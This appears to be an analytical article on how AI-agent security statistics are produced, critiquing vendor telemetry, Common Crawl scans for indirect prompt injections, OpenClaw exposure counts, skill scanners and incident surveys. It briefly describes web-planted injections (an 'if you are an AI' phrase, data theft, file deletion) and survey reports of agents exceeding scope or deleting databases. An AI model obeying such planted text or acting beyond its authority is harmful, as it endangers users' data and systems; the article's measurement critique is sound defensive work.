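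Customers change the detector as well. Lakera lets them choose among sensitivity levels, and Bifrost, whose software can pass AI traffic to Check Point's detector, warns its users that the default policy is "intentionally strict". Customers who keep the default will have more detections than customers who relax it. Lakera's 2025 announcement also introduced automatic calibration, in which Guard learns what is normal for an application and adjusts its criteria. Lakera reported that noise fell by up to 90% within three weeks. With a 90% reduction, a new customer could have ten times as many false alarms in its first days as it will have a month later. A vendor that signs up many customers in May would then report a higher detection rate for that month, while a vendor that signs up few would see its rate fall as its existing customers' detectors calibrate.

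### Whose traffic the vendor sees

A vendor's customers aren't a random sample of organisations. Companies that pay to screen their AI traffic probably use agents more than most and may attract more attacks, which would make a vendor's rate too high for businesses in general. But they may be more careful about what their agents can reach, and attackers may prefer victims without protection, which would make the rate too low. Nobody can tell from the telemetry which effect is larger, because it contains no data on organisations that didn't buy the product.

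Some paying customers may be missing from the counts too. Check Point (2026) says in its privacy datasheet for AI Guardrails that when customers run the product in an environment they control, personal data stays there, except where support or similar services require otherwise. Banks and government agencies with strict data rules are likely to choose this arrangement. If they do, Check Point has little or no prompt data from some of the organisations whose experience would be most interesting.

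Tests add traffic that looks like an attack. Lakera advises companies that are evaluating Guard to run attack data through it, including public datasets, and to check how much it catches. This is good advice for a buyer. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer sends 100,000 prompts a month with a detection rate of 0.2%, or 200 detections, and then tests the product with 1,000 known attacks, of which it catches 900. The month's rate becomes

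1,100 / 101,000 ≈ 1.1%,

more than five times the usual level, with no attacker involved. Check Point also sells a service that attacks a customer's own agents to find weaknesses, and recommends repeating the test after every significant change. The company can presumably recognise much of this traffic and may well remove it before counting, but its report doesn't say.

### Repeats and blocked attempts

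The formula counts items, which often arrive in batches. Suppose a vendor records 1,000 detections in March from 50 campaigns, with 20 detections each. In May it again records 50 campaigns, and 49 are the same size as before, but the last planted its text on a popular web page and produced 4,020 detections. The total rises fivefold to 5,000 entirely because of that page. The median count per customer would not show the surge if the affected agents all belong to one customer, but it would rise if agents at most customers read the page.

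But if a vendor removes the repeats and counts the page once, its figure no longer shows that thousands of agents read the page. Counting campaigns is better for estimating how many attackers are active, and counting encounters is better for estimating how exposed agents are, so a vendor could publish both.

Sophos shows how far a count can shrink between the sensor and the analyst. Over two weeks its systems took in 11.8 trillion events, which a series of detectors, grouping steps and filters reduced to 81,573 high and critical alerts. That is one alert for about every 145 million events. Sophos also puts the average at fewer than 50 alerts per organisation, which makes it possible to estimate the denominator. If the average was just under 50, the data covered around

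81,573 / 50 ≈ 1,630

organisations. If all of the company's 625,000 customers had been included, the average would have been about 0.13, and "fewer than 50" would be a strange way to describe it. The study therefore probably covered a small part of the customer base, though Sophos could have settled the matter by printing the number.

Even an alert that survives all this filtering may be a false alarm. Kaspersky, another security company, processed about 400,000 alerts in its monitoring service in 2025 and passed on about 39,000 for further investigation, according to Sophos. A correct alert may also record an attack that the product blocked before it did any harm. Blocked attempts are useful to a customer choosing a product, but a detector is most likely to have missed the attacks that got through.

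Counts of blocked attempts can also understate a serious threat. Rojas-Carulla told eSecurity Planet that indirect attacks on agents succeed with fewer attempts than direct ones, though the article gives no counts. Suppose a direct attack takes 50 tries to succeed and an indirect one takes 2. If attackers switch from direct to indirect attacks, detections could fall by 96% while the number of successful attacks stays the same.

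The detector's errors can understate a threat in the same way. If attacks double in prevalence while attackers learn to evade the detector and halve the share it catches, the product p·s stays the same and the chart stays flat. Improving the detector can also hide a rise. In the second worked example, suppose a good update cuts the false-positive rate from 0.455% back to 0.055% while the prevalence of attacks doubles to 0.1%. The detection rate drops from 0.5% to about 0.145%, and a journalist would report that attacks had fallen by 70% when they had doubled. Telemetry also misses attacks in which the AI's part leaves no trace in the logs, as Sophos concedes. The gaps in Check Point's method are therefore no reason to assume that its fivefold figure is too high.

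### What vendors could publish safely

Vendors have good reasons for keeping most of their telemetry private. Prompts contain contracts, medical details and passwords, and a vendor that released them would break its agreements and probably the law. Removing names doesn't solve this, because a description of an unreleased product can identify the company. Even a table of totals can reveal a customer if only two energy firms in a region use the vendor's software.

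None of this applies to the overall denominators. Check Point could state how many items it scanned each month, and how many customers they came from, without revealing anything about any individual customer. For regions and industries, it could leave out groups with fewer than, say, ten customers and give ranges for the rest. The remaining objection is commercial, since competitors and investors would want to know how many customers use a new product. A vendor worried about this could publish an index instead, for instance with March set to 100 and May at 240, though this would still reveal how fast the product is growing.

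Check Point could disclose less and still help readers more by reporting on a fixed panel of customers. The company would include only customers who used the product every month from January to May, keep their settings constant, and report the group's detection rate, so that new customers could not change the figure. The panel would leave out customers who stopped using the product, and false alarms may fall as calibration proceeds. But Check Point already has the data to calculate this rate, and a fivefold rise within a fixed panel would be much better evidence than a fivefold rise in a median across an unknown mix of customers.

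Vendors can also reasonably keep their detection rules secret, but not the dates on which those rules changed. CrowdStrike and Google already publish such dates. CrowdStrike's notes also name the kinds of disguise that its detector has become better at recognising, which the company evidently considers safe to disclose. Check Point could mark on its chart each month in which Lakera released a new prompt-injection model.

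Better still, a vendor could score every version of its detector on the same private collection of known attacks and harmless documents, and publish the two error rates. Lakera already does something close to this, as it reports having fixed its testing setup for the 2025 release so that results would be comparable. With s and f in hand, anyone could turn a detection rate r into an estimate of the prevalence:

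p = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the second worked example, a rate of 0.5% with f at 0.455% and s at 90% gives the true prevalence of 0.05%. When false alarms dominate, a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the vendor had measured f as 0.40%, the formula would give 0.11%, more than twice the true value. The vendor's test collection might also be easier or harder than real traffic.

The vendor can partly solve that problem by reviewing a sample of its own detections. If its analysts draw 400 flagged items at random and find that 180 are real attacks, then about 45% of all detections are real, give or take 5 percentage points. Staff who already have access to the data could do this in a few days, and no customer's text would leave the company. The review wouldn't reveal attacks the detector missed, but it would distinguish a rise in attacks from a rise in false alarms. To distinguish either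 from the effect of a change to the detector, the vendor could rerun the May version on March's traffic. Lakera's Policy Impact Simulator already shows customers how different settings would have affected their past traffic, so the technique exists, at least for prompts the vendor is allowed to keep.

Vendors also argue that they see things nobody else can. Sophos accurately describes its scale and reach as "a vantage point few others hold". An early, imperfect figure is worth having. If Check Point had waited for perfect data before mentioning long payloads, defenders would have had less warning of what may be a real change. But readers depend more on the vendor to describe how it counted when fewer people can see the traffic.

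A vendor could hire an outside auditor to check the data it has to keep private. The auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement and publish only a short statement on whether the rate was correct and the months were comparable. A vendor may see little reason to pay for an audit to support a report it gives away as marketing, but publishing the denominators and the dates of rule changes would cost almost nothing.

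## Vendor figures against outside data

Nobody outside Check Point can recount its detections, but other teams can repeat a scan of public material if the first team published its method. For older kinds of attack, researchers have also compared vendors' data with independent records.

### Prompt injections on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Google chose the archive partly so that others could reproduce the work. Each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from static sites such as blogs and forums. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers, so it misses most social media.

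Google's team filtered the pages in three steps. A program looked for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's language model Gemini then judged whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place. Finally, people reviewed what was left. Most of the raw matches were harmless, often research papers and security articles that quoted injections as examples, so an unfiltered count would mainly have measured how much people write about prompt injection.

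Most of the remaining injections were pranks, marketing, requests about how AI tools should summarise a page, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections tried to steal data, and others would have deleted every file on the user's machine. Google's team judged these crude and found few of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, which the team took as a sign of growing interest.

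An outsider can download the same snapshots but cannot repeat the whole analysis. Google published only a few sample phrases, and it did not disclose its instructions to Gemini or the number of pages in any category. A second team would have to write its own phrases and build its own classifier. If that team found a rise of 10%, it couldn't tell whether Google had made a mistake or had searched for different things.

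The missing counts also make the 32% hard to interpret. A rise from 25 pages to 33 is 32%, and so is a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. If injections appear independently of each other, chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about the square root of their sum, which is 7.6 for the small pair and 76 for the large one. Chance could therefore easily explain a rise of 8 pages, but not a rise of 800. Google also didn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, though outsiders can check the sizes. If one snapshot had 2.2 billion pages and the next 2.9 billion, the count would rise by 32% even with the same rate per page.

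The closest thing to an independent replication comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases. They got 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as real injections, on 285 hosts. Of the confirmed injections, 5,408 were in headers, the technical lines that a server sends ahead of a page. The researchers accepted all header matches as genuine, because such a phrase has hardly any innocent reason to be there. Without the headers, the share of matches that survived review was

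(12,075 − 5,408) / (27,860 − 5,408) ≈ 0.30.

About 70% of the matches in the pages themselves were thus false alarms, which supports Google's account of the problem.

Check Point Research cited the same scan beside its fivefold rise. The roughly 15,300 payloads it cited include 3,312 that Khodayari and colleagues found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Those 3,312 didn't come from the 1.2 billion addresses, so the rate of one payload per 78,000 addresses is too high. The rate for Common Crawl alone is about one per 99,000. The two sources also differ in how widely injections were spread across hosts. Common Crawl turned up an average of 42 injections per affected host, while the search engines turned up fewer than two per host but added 1,757 hosts.

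Because injections cluster like this, a few sites can move a trend. One template, which tells the AI system to write a story, appeared 1,463 times on just two hosts. If Common Crawl covered those hosts more thoroughly one month, the total would jump even if nobody had planted anything new. Khodayari and colleagues studied a single snapshot, so their results can't be used to check Google's 32%. Somebody could check it by searching for their phrases in the November and February snapshots and counting hosts as well as pages.

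Their findings do agree with Google's about how unsophisticated the injections are. The most common template asks the AI system to return random numbers. The researchers also tested injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and that peak came from smaller models reading a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns on the web. Forcepoint's researchers did take templates shared across several sites as a sign of organised tooling. They may be right, but people also copy jokes, which could explain why the random-number template appeared on 373 hosts.

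None of this tests Check Point's fivefold rise. The nearest outside check would be to search the March to May snapshots. A flat result wouldn't refute the company, because its customers' agents might have encountered the malicious text in emails or opened the same poisoned pages more often. A steep rise would make the company's interpretation more plausible, but it wouldn't confirm the size of the increase.

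### Settings files in published packages

A vendor can also scan public material, which produces figures that are much easier to check than its telemetry. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* describes a scan of npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, for a settings file that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps in a developer's project folder. When a developer approves a new command from the agent by choosing "allow always", Claude Code saves the exact command in this file, including any password it contains. A developer who later publishes the folder as a package may publish the password with it.

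Lakera's program followed npm's public feed of changes and opened each new or updated package. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 (0.9%) contained the settings file. Lakera found credentials such as passwords and access tokens in 33 of these files, across 30 packages, or about one in every 1,550 packages checked.

Lakera's count of 428 is about as easy to check as a vendor's figure can be. The file has a fixed name, so counting it needs no classifier, and according to Lakera, npm keeps published packages permanently. But Lakera didn't give the dates of its scan, so an outsider can pick any week and see whether the share is close to 0.9%, but can't assemble the same 46,500 packages. The figure of 33 depends more on judgement, because Lakera's list of what it found includes logins for developers' local test accounts, which another team might reasonably leave out.

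The denominator counts packages published or updated during the scan, whether or not their developers use Claude Code, so the risk to a developer who does could be well above 0.9%. Anyone could have read the credentials in the 33 files, and Lakera sensibly advises the owners to replace them, but the scan could not detect whether anyone had used them.

### How many OpenClaw agents were exposed

OpenClaw is a free personal AI agent that runs on the user's machine and can connect to email, calendars and messaging apps. It quickly became popular in late January 2026, while its developer changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. By default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but many users opened its control page to the internet. Several companies that scan the internet counted these exposed instances within about ten days of each other.

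Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported 21,639 exposed OpenClaw instances on 31 January. The security firm Bitsight found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates that report to 9 February.

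| Company | Exposed instances | Period | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 21,639 | 31 January 2026 | Control pages titled with one of the two older names |
| Bitsight (Cruz) | Over 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February 2026 | Distinct instances seen on any day, on one port |
| SecurityScorecard (Infosecurity Magazine) | 40,214 | Reported 9 February 2026 | Instances, on 28,663 internet addresses |

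The largest total is nearly twice the smallest, but much of the gap comes from when and how each company counted. OpenClaw was spreading fast, and Censys had seen the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Bitsight counted every instance it saw over 13 days, including any that had since gone offline, while Censys counted what it could find on one date. Bitsight also looked only at OpenClaw's default port (a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections). One address can show only one instance at a time on a given port, so Bitsight's total is probably close to a count of addresses. If so, it should be compared with SecurityScorecard's 28,663 addresses, and the two totals nearly match.

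Another possible cause is visible only because Censys published its search query. The query matches pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", but Cruz saw the first instances under the name OpenClaw on 30 January, the day before Censys' count. If the newest version also had a new title, the query would have missed it.

Cruz was just as open about Bitsight's limits. The company's routine scan checks hundreds of ports and takes a long time to cover the internet. It found only about 350 instances on 27 January, which he explains were just the ones it happened to reach that day. He also debunked a popular map of OpenClaw's global spread, which actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015. He could tell from years of scanning that the clusters were in the wrong places.

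By late March the totals were much further apart. According to Penligent, a security company, the figures in press reports based on SecurityScorecard's counts had risen from over 40,000 to more than 135,000 and then to more than 220,000. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI into an Attack Surface* points readers to a dashboard that updates every 15 minutes, so two journalists can quote it correctly at different times and print different numbers. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, repeats a figure of more than 500,000 for late March. But CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that a search of Censys' data on 31 March found 63,070.

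The CyberDesserts article compares Censys' March figure of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's February figure of 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. Compared with Censys' own January figure of 21,639, exposure would have nearly tripled in two months. Neither comparison is reliable, because the first mixes two companies' methods and the second mixes two different Censys queries. The January query searched by page title, while the March query used Censys' product label on specific ports. To measure the change, someone would have to run the same query for both dates.

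Even a perfect count of exposed instances wouldn't measure incidents. Most of the instances that Censys found still required a token, a kind of password, although Cruz showed that OpenClaw would accept the single letter "a" as a token. SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to earlier breach activity, but that doesn't establish that anyone broke in through the agent.

### Three scanners, one collection of add-ons

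The internet-scanning companies were at least looking for the same program, but scanners that judge whether something is dangerous agree much less, even on identical files. OpenClaw users can install add-ons called skills from a public registry, ClawHub. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners across that registry. VirusTotal runs files past many antivirus engines, a static analyser inspects code without running it, and SkillSpector uses a language model to look for skills with too much authority or hidden behaviour.

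Of the 35,600 skills that at least one of the three scanners flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 468 (1.3%) by all three. In the study, Cohen's kappa between pairs of scanners ranged from 0.045 to 0.082, where 0 means two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree.

A vendor could therefore report very different shares of "dangerous" skills from this registry, depending on which scanner results it counts. The share is about 0.7% if all three scanners must agree, 7.75% according to VirusTotal alone, and about 53% if one flag is enough. CyberDesserts' article cites the security company Snyk as finding prompt-injection risk in 36% of available skills. That figure falls within the range, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for it.

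The scanners disagree partly because they are designed to find different problems. VirusTotal looks for malware in a skill's code, while SkillSpector looks for excessive powers, and a skill may well have one problem without the other. A similar study outside AI suggests that there are other reasons too. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) ran three scanners on packaged software from the public library Docker Hub. All three look for known flaws in software packages, so their purposes are much more alike. Yet of the 80.7 million distinct findings they reported, 66.8% came from one scanner alone and only 2.7% from all three.

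Comparing scanners with each other can't show which one is right. *After the Party* (2026), another study of OpenClaw skills, compared them with a reference standard instead. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the real problems. The study concludes that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote of several can replace a proper check.

### Denial-of-service attacks

Nobody has yet published a large-scale comparison of several vendors' private telemetry on AI agents with independent measurements. Researchers have made such a comparison for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024) reviewed 24 industry reports and then analysed ten data sets covering 2019 to mid-2023. Several of the researchers worked for Netscout or Akamai, which sell protection against these attacks, and this gave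 the study access to data that outsiders rarely see.

Most of the reports covered 2022. The paper found vague language, little explanation of method and some selective use of numbers. Even the most detailed reports didn't clearly explain how the company identified an attack, and they didn't relate the number of attacks to growth in traffic or users. Most companies reported more attacks, but F5 reported a 9.7% fall and Arelion a "dramatic" one. The reports also disagreed about reflection attacks, in which the attacker sends requests to other people's servers under a forged return address so that the replies flood the victim. These attacks rose in two reports and fell in three.

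The data sets came from three kinds of source. Network telescopes record stray replies that servers under attack send to blocks of unused internet addresses. Honeypots are decoy machines that attackers mistake for useful servers. Protection companies and internet exchanges, where networks connect to each other, see the traffic that passes through their equipment. To compare the data sets, the researchers divided each weekly count by that source's median for its first 15 weeks. This let the companies share their trends without revealing how many attacks they had seen.

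The trends agreed only partly. Direct attacks, which send traffic straight to the victim, rose over the whole period at four of the five sources that recorded them but fell slightly at Akamai. Akamai's customers must own a block of internet addresses that the company can reroute through its network, so they probably face different attacks from everyone else. Reflection attacks rose in 2020 and fell in 2021 at all five relevant sources, although they often peaked at different times.

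Netscout reported that reflection attacks fell by 17% in 2022 and credited an industry campaign against forged return addresses. The study's other sources also recorded drops between 2021 and 2022, of various sizes. These drops support Netscout's claim that attacks fell, but they don't confirm the 17% figure or prove that the campaign was the cause. Netscout also had no obvious reason to invent a decline, since it sells protection against these attacks.

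The researchers also checked whether different observers recorded the same victims. They counted each victim address on a given date as one target, which produced about 28.5 million targets across the two telescopes (UCSD and ORION) and the two honeypots (Hopscotch and AmpPot).

| Group of targets | Share that the other source also saw |
|---|---|
| All targets from the four academic observers | 0.55% appeared at all four |
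| Targets that AmpPot saw | 57% appeared at Hopscotch |
| Targets that ORION saw | 87% appeared at UCSD |
| Targets that UCSD saw | 14% appeared at ORION |
| Targets in Netscout's comparison data | 23% appeared at an academic observer |
| Targets in Akamai's data | 33% appeared at an academic observer |

The 0.55% is low because telescopes and honeypots detect different types of attack, and very few victims suffered both. The two honeypots, which detect the same type of attack, overlapped much more. The ORION and UCSD percentages count the same shared targets but divide them by different totals. UCSD monitors more than 20 times as many addresses, so it detected most of ORION's targets, while ORION detected few of UCSD's. Readers therefore need to know which list is the denominator to interpret an overlap percentage.

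For the Netscout comparison, the researchers sent the company a combined list of targets, and Netscout returned those that matched its own records. It found between 2% and 6% of each academic observer's targets. The share rose to 20% for targets that all four academic observers had seen, probably because larger attacks are visible from more places. Netscout found fewer matches than it otherwise would have because it used only about 28% of its alerts, left out those it rated below medium severity, and held some of the data in anonymised form.

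### What carries over to AI agents

Agent security vendors could match lists in the same way, as long as two observers can recognise the same event. An address and a date are enough to identify a denial-of-service attack. For prompt injection, the nearest equivalent is the web address of a poisoned page or the exact text of the payload. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 11,722 pages. They could send that list to Check Point, which could report how many of the pages its customers' agents had opened in March and how many in May, without naming any customer.

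The match would miss a lot, including instructions hidden in private emails or internal documents, which have no public address. It would also miss attacks in which the text is rewritten for each victim. Flooding a server sends traffic across networks that other people can monitor, but no network telescope could detect an agent reading a malicious file on a company laptop. The only records of that may be held by the company, its security vendor and the provider of its AI model.

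Decoys should transfer better to AI agents. Cruz quotes somebody who set up a honeypot on OpenClaw's default port and received the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, while more skilled ones skipped the AI and attacked the software around it. A group of universities could run decoy agents for years and publish the trend, which readers could compare with vendors' figures. Decoys would attract attackers who scan for exposed machines, but would provide little information about attacks aimed at a particular firm.

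The denial-of-service figures don't carry over to AI agent incidents, because they describe a different kind of attack and end in 2023. Researchers have studied denial-of-service attacks since about 2000 and still use different thresholds for what counts as one. Hiesgen and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the definition altered honeypots' target counts by 15% to 45%. Vendors of agent security have had much less time to settle on definitions, so closer agreement between them would be surprising.

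### Why low overlap doesn't mean fabrication

Honest observers who each see part of the picture will produce low overlap. Suppose three vendors each catch 30% of all real attacks, independently of each other and without a single false alarm. The chance that all three catch a given attack is

0.3³ = 0.027,

and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

In this example, only about 4% of the attacks that at least one vendor catches appear in all three vendors' data, and about 67% appear in just one vendor's. Every detection is correct, but each vendor's count is 70% too low. The Docker Hub scanners produced a similar pattern of overlap.

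False alarms can also produce low overlap, because different detectors tend to make different mistakes. Overlap alone therefore can't show whether the vendors are missing attacks or reporting false alarms. Somebody has to examine a sample of the events that only one vendor reported, as Khodayari and colleagues did with their matches.

When most of the events are real, overlap can even help to estimate how many attacks everyone missed. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Each of the two honeypots saw about 48% of the 28.5 million targets, or 13.7 million, and Hopscotch saw 57% of the targets that AmpPot saw. If AmpPot's targets were a fair sample of everything a honeypot could see, then Hopscotch's 13.7 million would be 57% of the total, which makes the total

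13.7 million / 0.57 ≈ 24 million.

Together the two honeypots recorded about 19.7 million targets, so both would have missed around 4 million. This estimate is rough. Attackers who use one honeypot are probably more likely to use the other, which would make the true total higher. Some of the targets that only one honeypot recorded may also have been false alarms, which would lower it. Two agent security vendors could make the same calculation from lists of malicious pages, but not from the percentages they publish now.

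A vendor fabricates data when it reports events it has no record of. Only an audit of the vendor's logs could detect this, and none of these studies was designed to do one. The denial-of-service study contains some evidence against fabrication. Academic observers using their own sensors had recorded 23% of the targets in Netscout's comparison data on the same dates. A company that invented its targets would be very unlikely to match so many. The other 77% may include mistakes as well as attacks that the academics could not detect, and the overlap can't distinguish between them.

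## Surveys reported as incident rates

Scans of the public web can't detect what happens inside a company, so survey organisers ask the people who work there. A security chief can report an agent that ran up a huge cloud bill or leaked files through a system no vendor monitors. The organisers then publish the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, usually without examining the reported events.

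Roundups still print survey percentages beside telemetry, as if both counted incidents. In a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, 65% of 418 respondents reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reported this as two thirds of organisations having "suffered" an incident. But the respondents were individual IT and security professionals, so if two colleagues both answered, their organisation would be counted twice.

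### From one in five to 95%

Companies that sell ways to secure or manage AI agents paid for most of these surveys. The lowest result, 19.5%, comes from NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026). The highest, 95%, comes from the security company Trellix, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*.

Another popular figure, 88%, comes from "State of AI Agent Security 2026", a report by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs. Articles sometimes cite the figure by the report's title alone. NeuralTrust's report, which found 19.5%, has the same title, so the title doesn't identify the survey.

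The table also includes a poll by the business software company ServiceNow, reported in ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, and a survey that the analyst firm EMA conducted with the security company Cequence, reported by Global Security Mag. The wording of Gravitee's question comes from CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026).

| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
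|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 164 security and data leaders, August to September 2025 | "A security incident related to AI agents", with no time limit | 19.5% |
| Token Security, with the Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | At least one incident involving an agent in the past year | 65% |
| Cequence, with EMA | 202 IT and security leaders at firms with 1,000 or more employees that use or are evaluating agents | An agent acting outside its intended scope, including near misses | 65% |
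| Gravitee | 750 technology executives in the US and UK, December 2025 | "Experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident in the past 12 months | 88% |
| ServiceNow | UK cybersecurity leaders; ITPro doesn't say how many | An agent-related security incident in the past year | 88% |
| Trellix | 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees | An insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system in the past 12 months | 95% |

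Two of the percentages appear twice, but the matching figures don't necessarily corroborate each other. Cequence asked about agents exceeding their scope, while the Cloud Security Alliance asked about security incidents. Gravitee included suspected incidents, and it is unclear from ITPro's article whether ServiceNow did.

### What respondents counted

Cequence's 65% combines the 29% who reported measurable business impact, such as data exposure or financial loss, with the 36% who caught a near miss before it did damage. The news site VentureBeat used a similar split in its June 2026 survey of 107 organisations. According to VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, 18% had a confirmed incident and another 36% had a near miss, for a headline figure of 54%.

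Near misses are worth counting, because an agent that tries to delete a database has acted outside its authority even if somebody stops it in time. But an insurer who read 65% as the share of firms with losses would overestimate it by more than a factor of two. Without the near misses, the Cequence and VentureBeat results are 29% and 18%, which are much closer to NeuralTrust's 19.5% than the headline figures are.

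We can't do the same subtraction with Gravitee's 88%, because the published figure combines experienced and suspected incidents, as does the 78% in Check Point's cloud report. Gravitee also seems to interpret "incident" broadly. Its press release illustrates the 88% with agents that exposed confidential data or deleted databases, but also with agents that "acted on outdated or incomplete information". Almost any company that uses agents could report that.

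Trellix's question was broader still in one respect. A company counted towards the 95% if its security chief linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to any insider incident, however minor. Insider incidents are those involving people or systems that already have legitimate access. On average, respondents attributed 28% of their insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems, 43% to careless people and 29% to deliberate abuse by people. The 28% and the 95% fit together easily. If each insider incident independently had a 28% chance of involving AI, a company with nine of them would have a

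1 − 0.72⁹ ≈ 0.95

chance of at least one that did. Like Check Point's share of organisations with at least one high-risk prompt, the 95% depends heavily on how many events each company has.

The mix of companies matters too. In NeuralTrust's survey, 46% of respondents said their organisation had not yet started with AI agents. If all the incidents happened at the other 54%, the rate among organisations with agents was

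19.5 / 54 ≈ 36%.

(NeuralTrust's summary puts adoption at 72%, which doesn't match its own question about adoption and would make the rate 27%.) Large companies also have more agents, so more can go wrong. VentureBeat found incidents or near misses at 49% of companies with 101 to 1,000 employees and at 63% of larger ones. The 63% is close to the 65% from Cequence, which also surveyed large companies and counted near misses. But VentureBeat had only about 36 companies in its group of larger companies, so the match may be partly luck.

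Differences in definition can't explain all the variation between surveys. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published two surveys on agents within a week, one for Token Security and one paid for by the agent security company Zenity. The Zenity survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found that 47% of 445 respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 65% in the Token Security survey. With random samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points, and this gap is 18.

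The Zenity survey took place two to four months earlier, when companies probably had fewer agents. Each sponsor helped write its questionnaire. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* describes the 65% as covering any "AI agent or autonomous workflow", and a workflow could be ordinary automation. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people. The press releases don't give enough detail to tell these explanations apart.

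Puzzlingly, nobody in the Token survey reported an incident with no material business impact. About 272 people had reported an incident, and if even 5% of those incidents had been harmless, the chance that none of the 272 would say so is roughly one in a million. Perhaps respondents used the word "incident" only for events that did damage. In that case the survey's 65% should be compared with Cequence's 29%, and their results differ widely. Or perhaps something in the questionnaire discouraged people from answering "none".

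A publisher's commercial interest in selling security doesn't predict very well how high its figure is. VentureBeat doesn't depend on selling agent security, yet it put 54% in its headline. NeuralTrust sells agent security and published the lowest figure in the table, 19.5%, although it called this an "incident", an "event" and a "breach" in different places.

### Who answers, and how much one answer can matter

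The best-known criticism of security surveys predates AI agents. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley examined estimates of how much money people lose to cybercrime and identified three problems. These problems affect a yes-or-no question to very different degrees.

A yes-or-no question is fully exposed to self-selection. Florêncio and Herley gave the example of a survey that 50% of victims answer but only 10% of everyone else. Suppose 30% of companies have had an agent incident. With those response rates, the share of victims among the answers is

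(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.68.

A true rate of 30% becomes a published rate of 68%, even though every respondent told the truth. A larger sample wouldn't correct this, because the additional respondents would select themselves in the same way.

Organisations that have had an agent incident may be more likely to answer these surveys, because people shopping for a product are more likely to open a questionnaire about it. In VentureBeat's survey, 42% of organisations that had experienced an incident or near miss planned to adopt, add or replace agent security tools within 90 days, compared with 14% of those that hadn't.

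But victims might also keep quiet. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and reported that 53% admitted withholding breach reports for fear of a backlash. If victims were half as likely as others to answer, the 30% in the example would fall to about 18%. NeuralTrust and the Cloud Security Alliance both describe their methods but not how many people they invited, so readers can't estimate the response rate. VentureBeat says that its sample is self-selected and that readers should treat the results as a rough guide.

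The second problem, a few answers dominating an average, hardly affects a yes-or-no question. Each respondent adds at most one yes, so a false answer among Gravitee's 750 moves the result by 0.13 percentage points. The problem is serious for questions that ask for an amount. Respondents can't report a loss below zero but can overstate one without limit, so the errors don't cancel out. Florêncio and Herley calculated that one person who claims a $50,000 loss in a survey of 1,000 people can add $10 billion to a national estimate.

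Gravitee's report contains a number of this kind. It estimated that large American and British firms run 3 million AI agents. According to CSO Online, Gravitee multiplied the average number of agents per respondent's company, 36.9, by government estimates of 85,250 such firms. If the questionnaire allowed respondents to enter any number, one who entered 10,000 agents would have raised the total by

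10,000 / 750 × 85,250 ≈ 1.1 million,

or more than a third of the published estimate. ServiceNow's poll gives another reason for caution. In ITPro's account, 51% of firms had between 100 and 999 agents and 38% had upwards of 1,000, which implies an average of at least 430. That is nearly 12 times Gravitee's average. The ServiceNow poll is more recent and may have covered larger firms, but the respondents may also have had different ideas of what counts as an agent.

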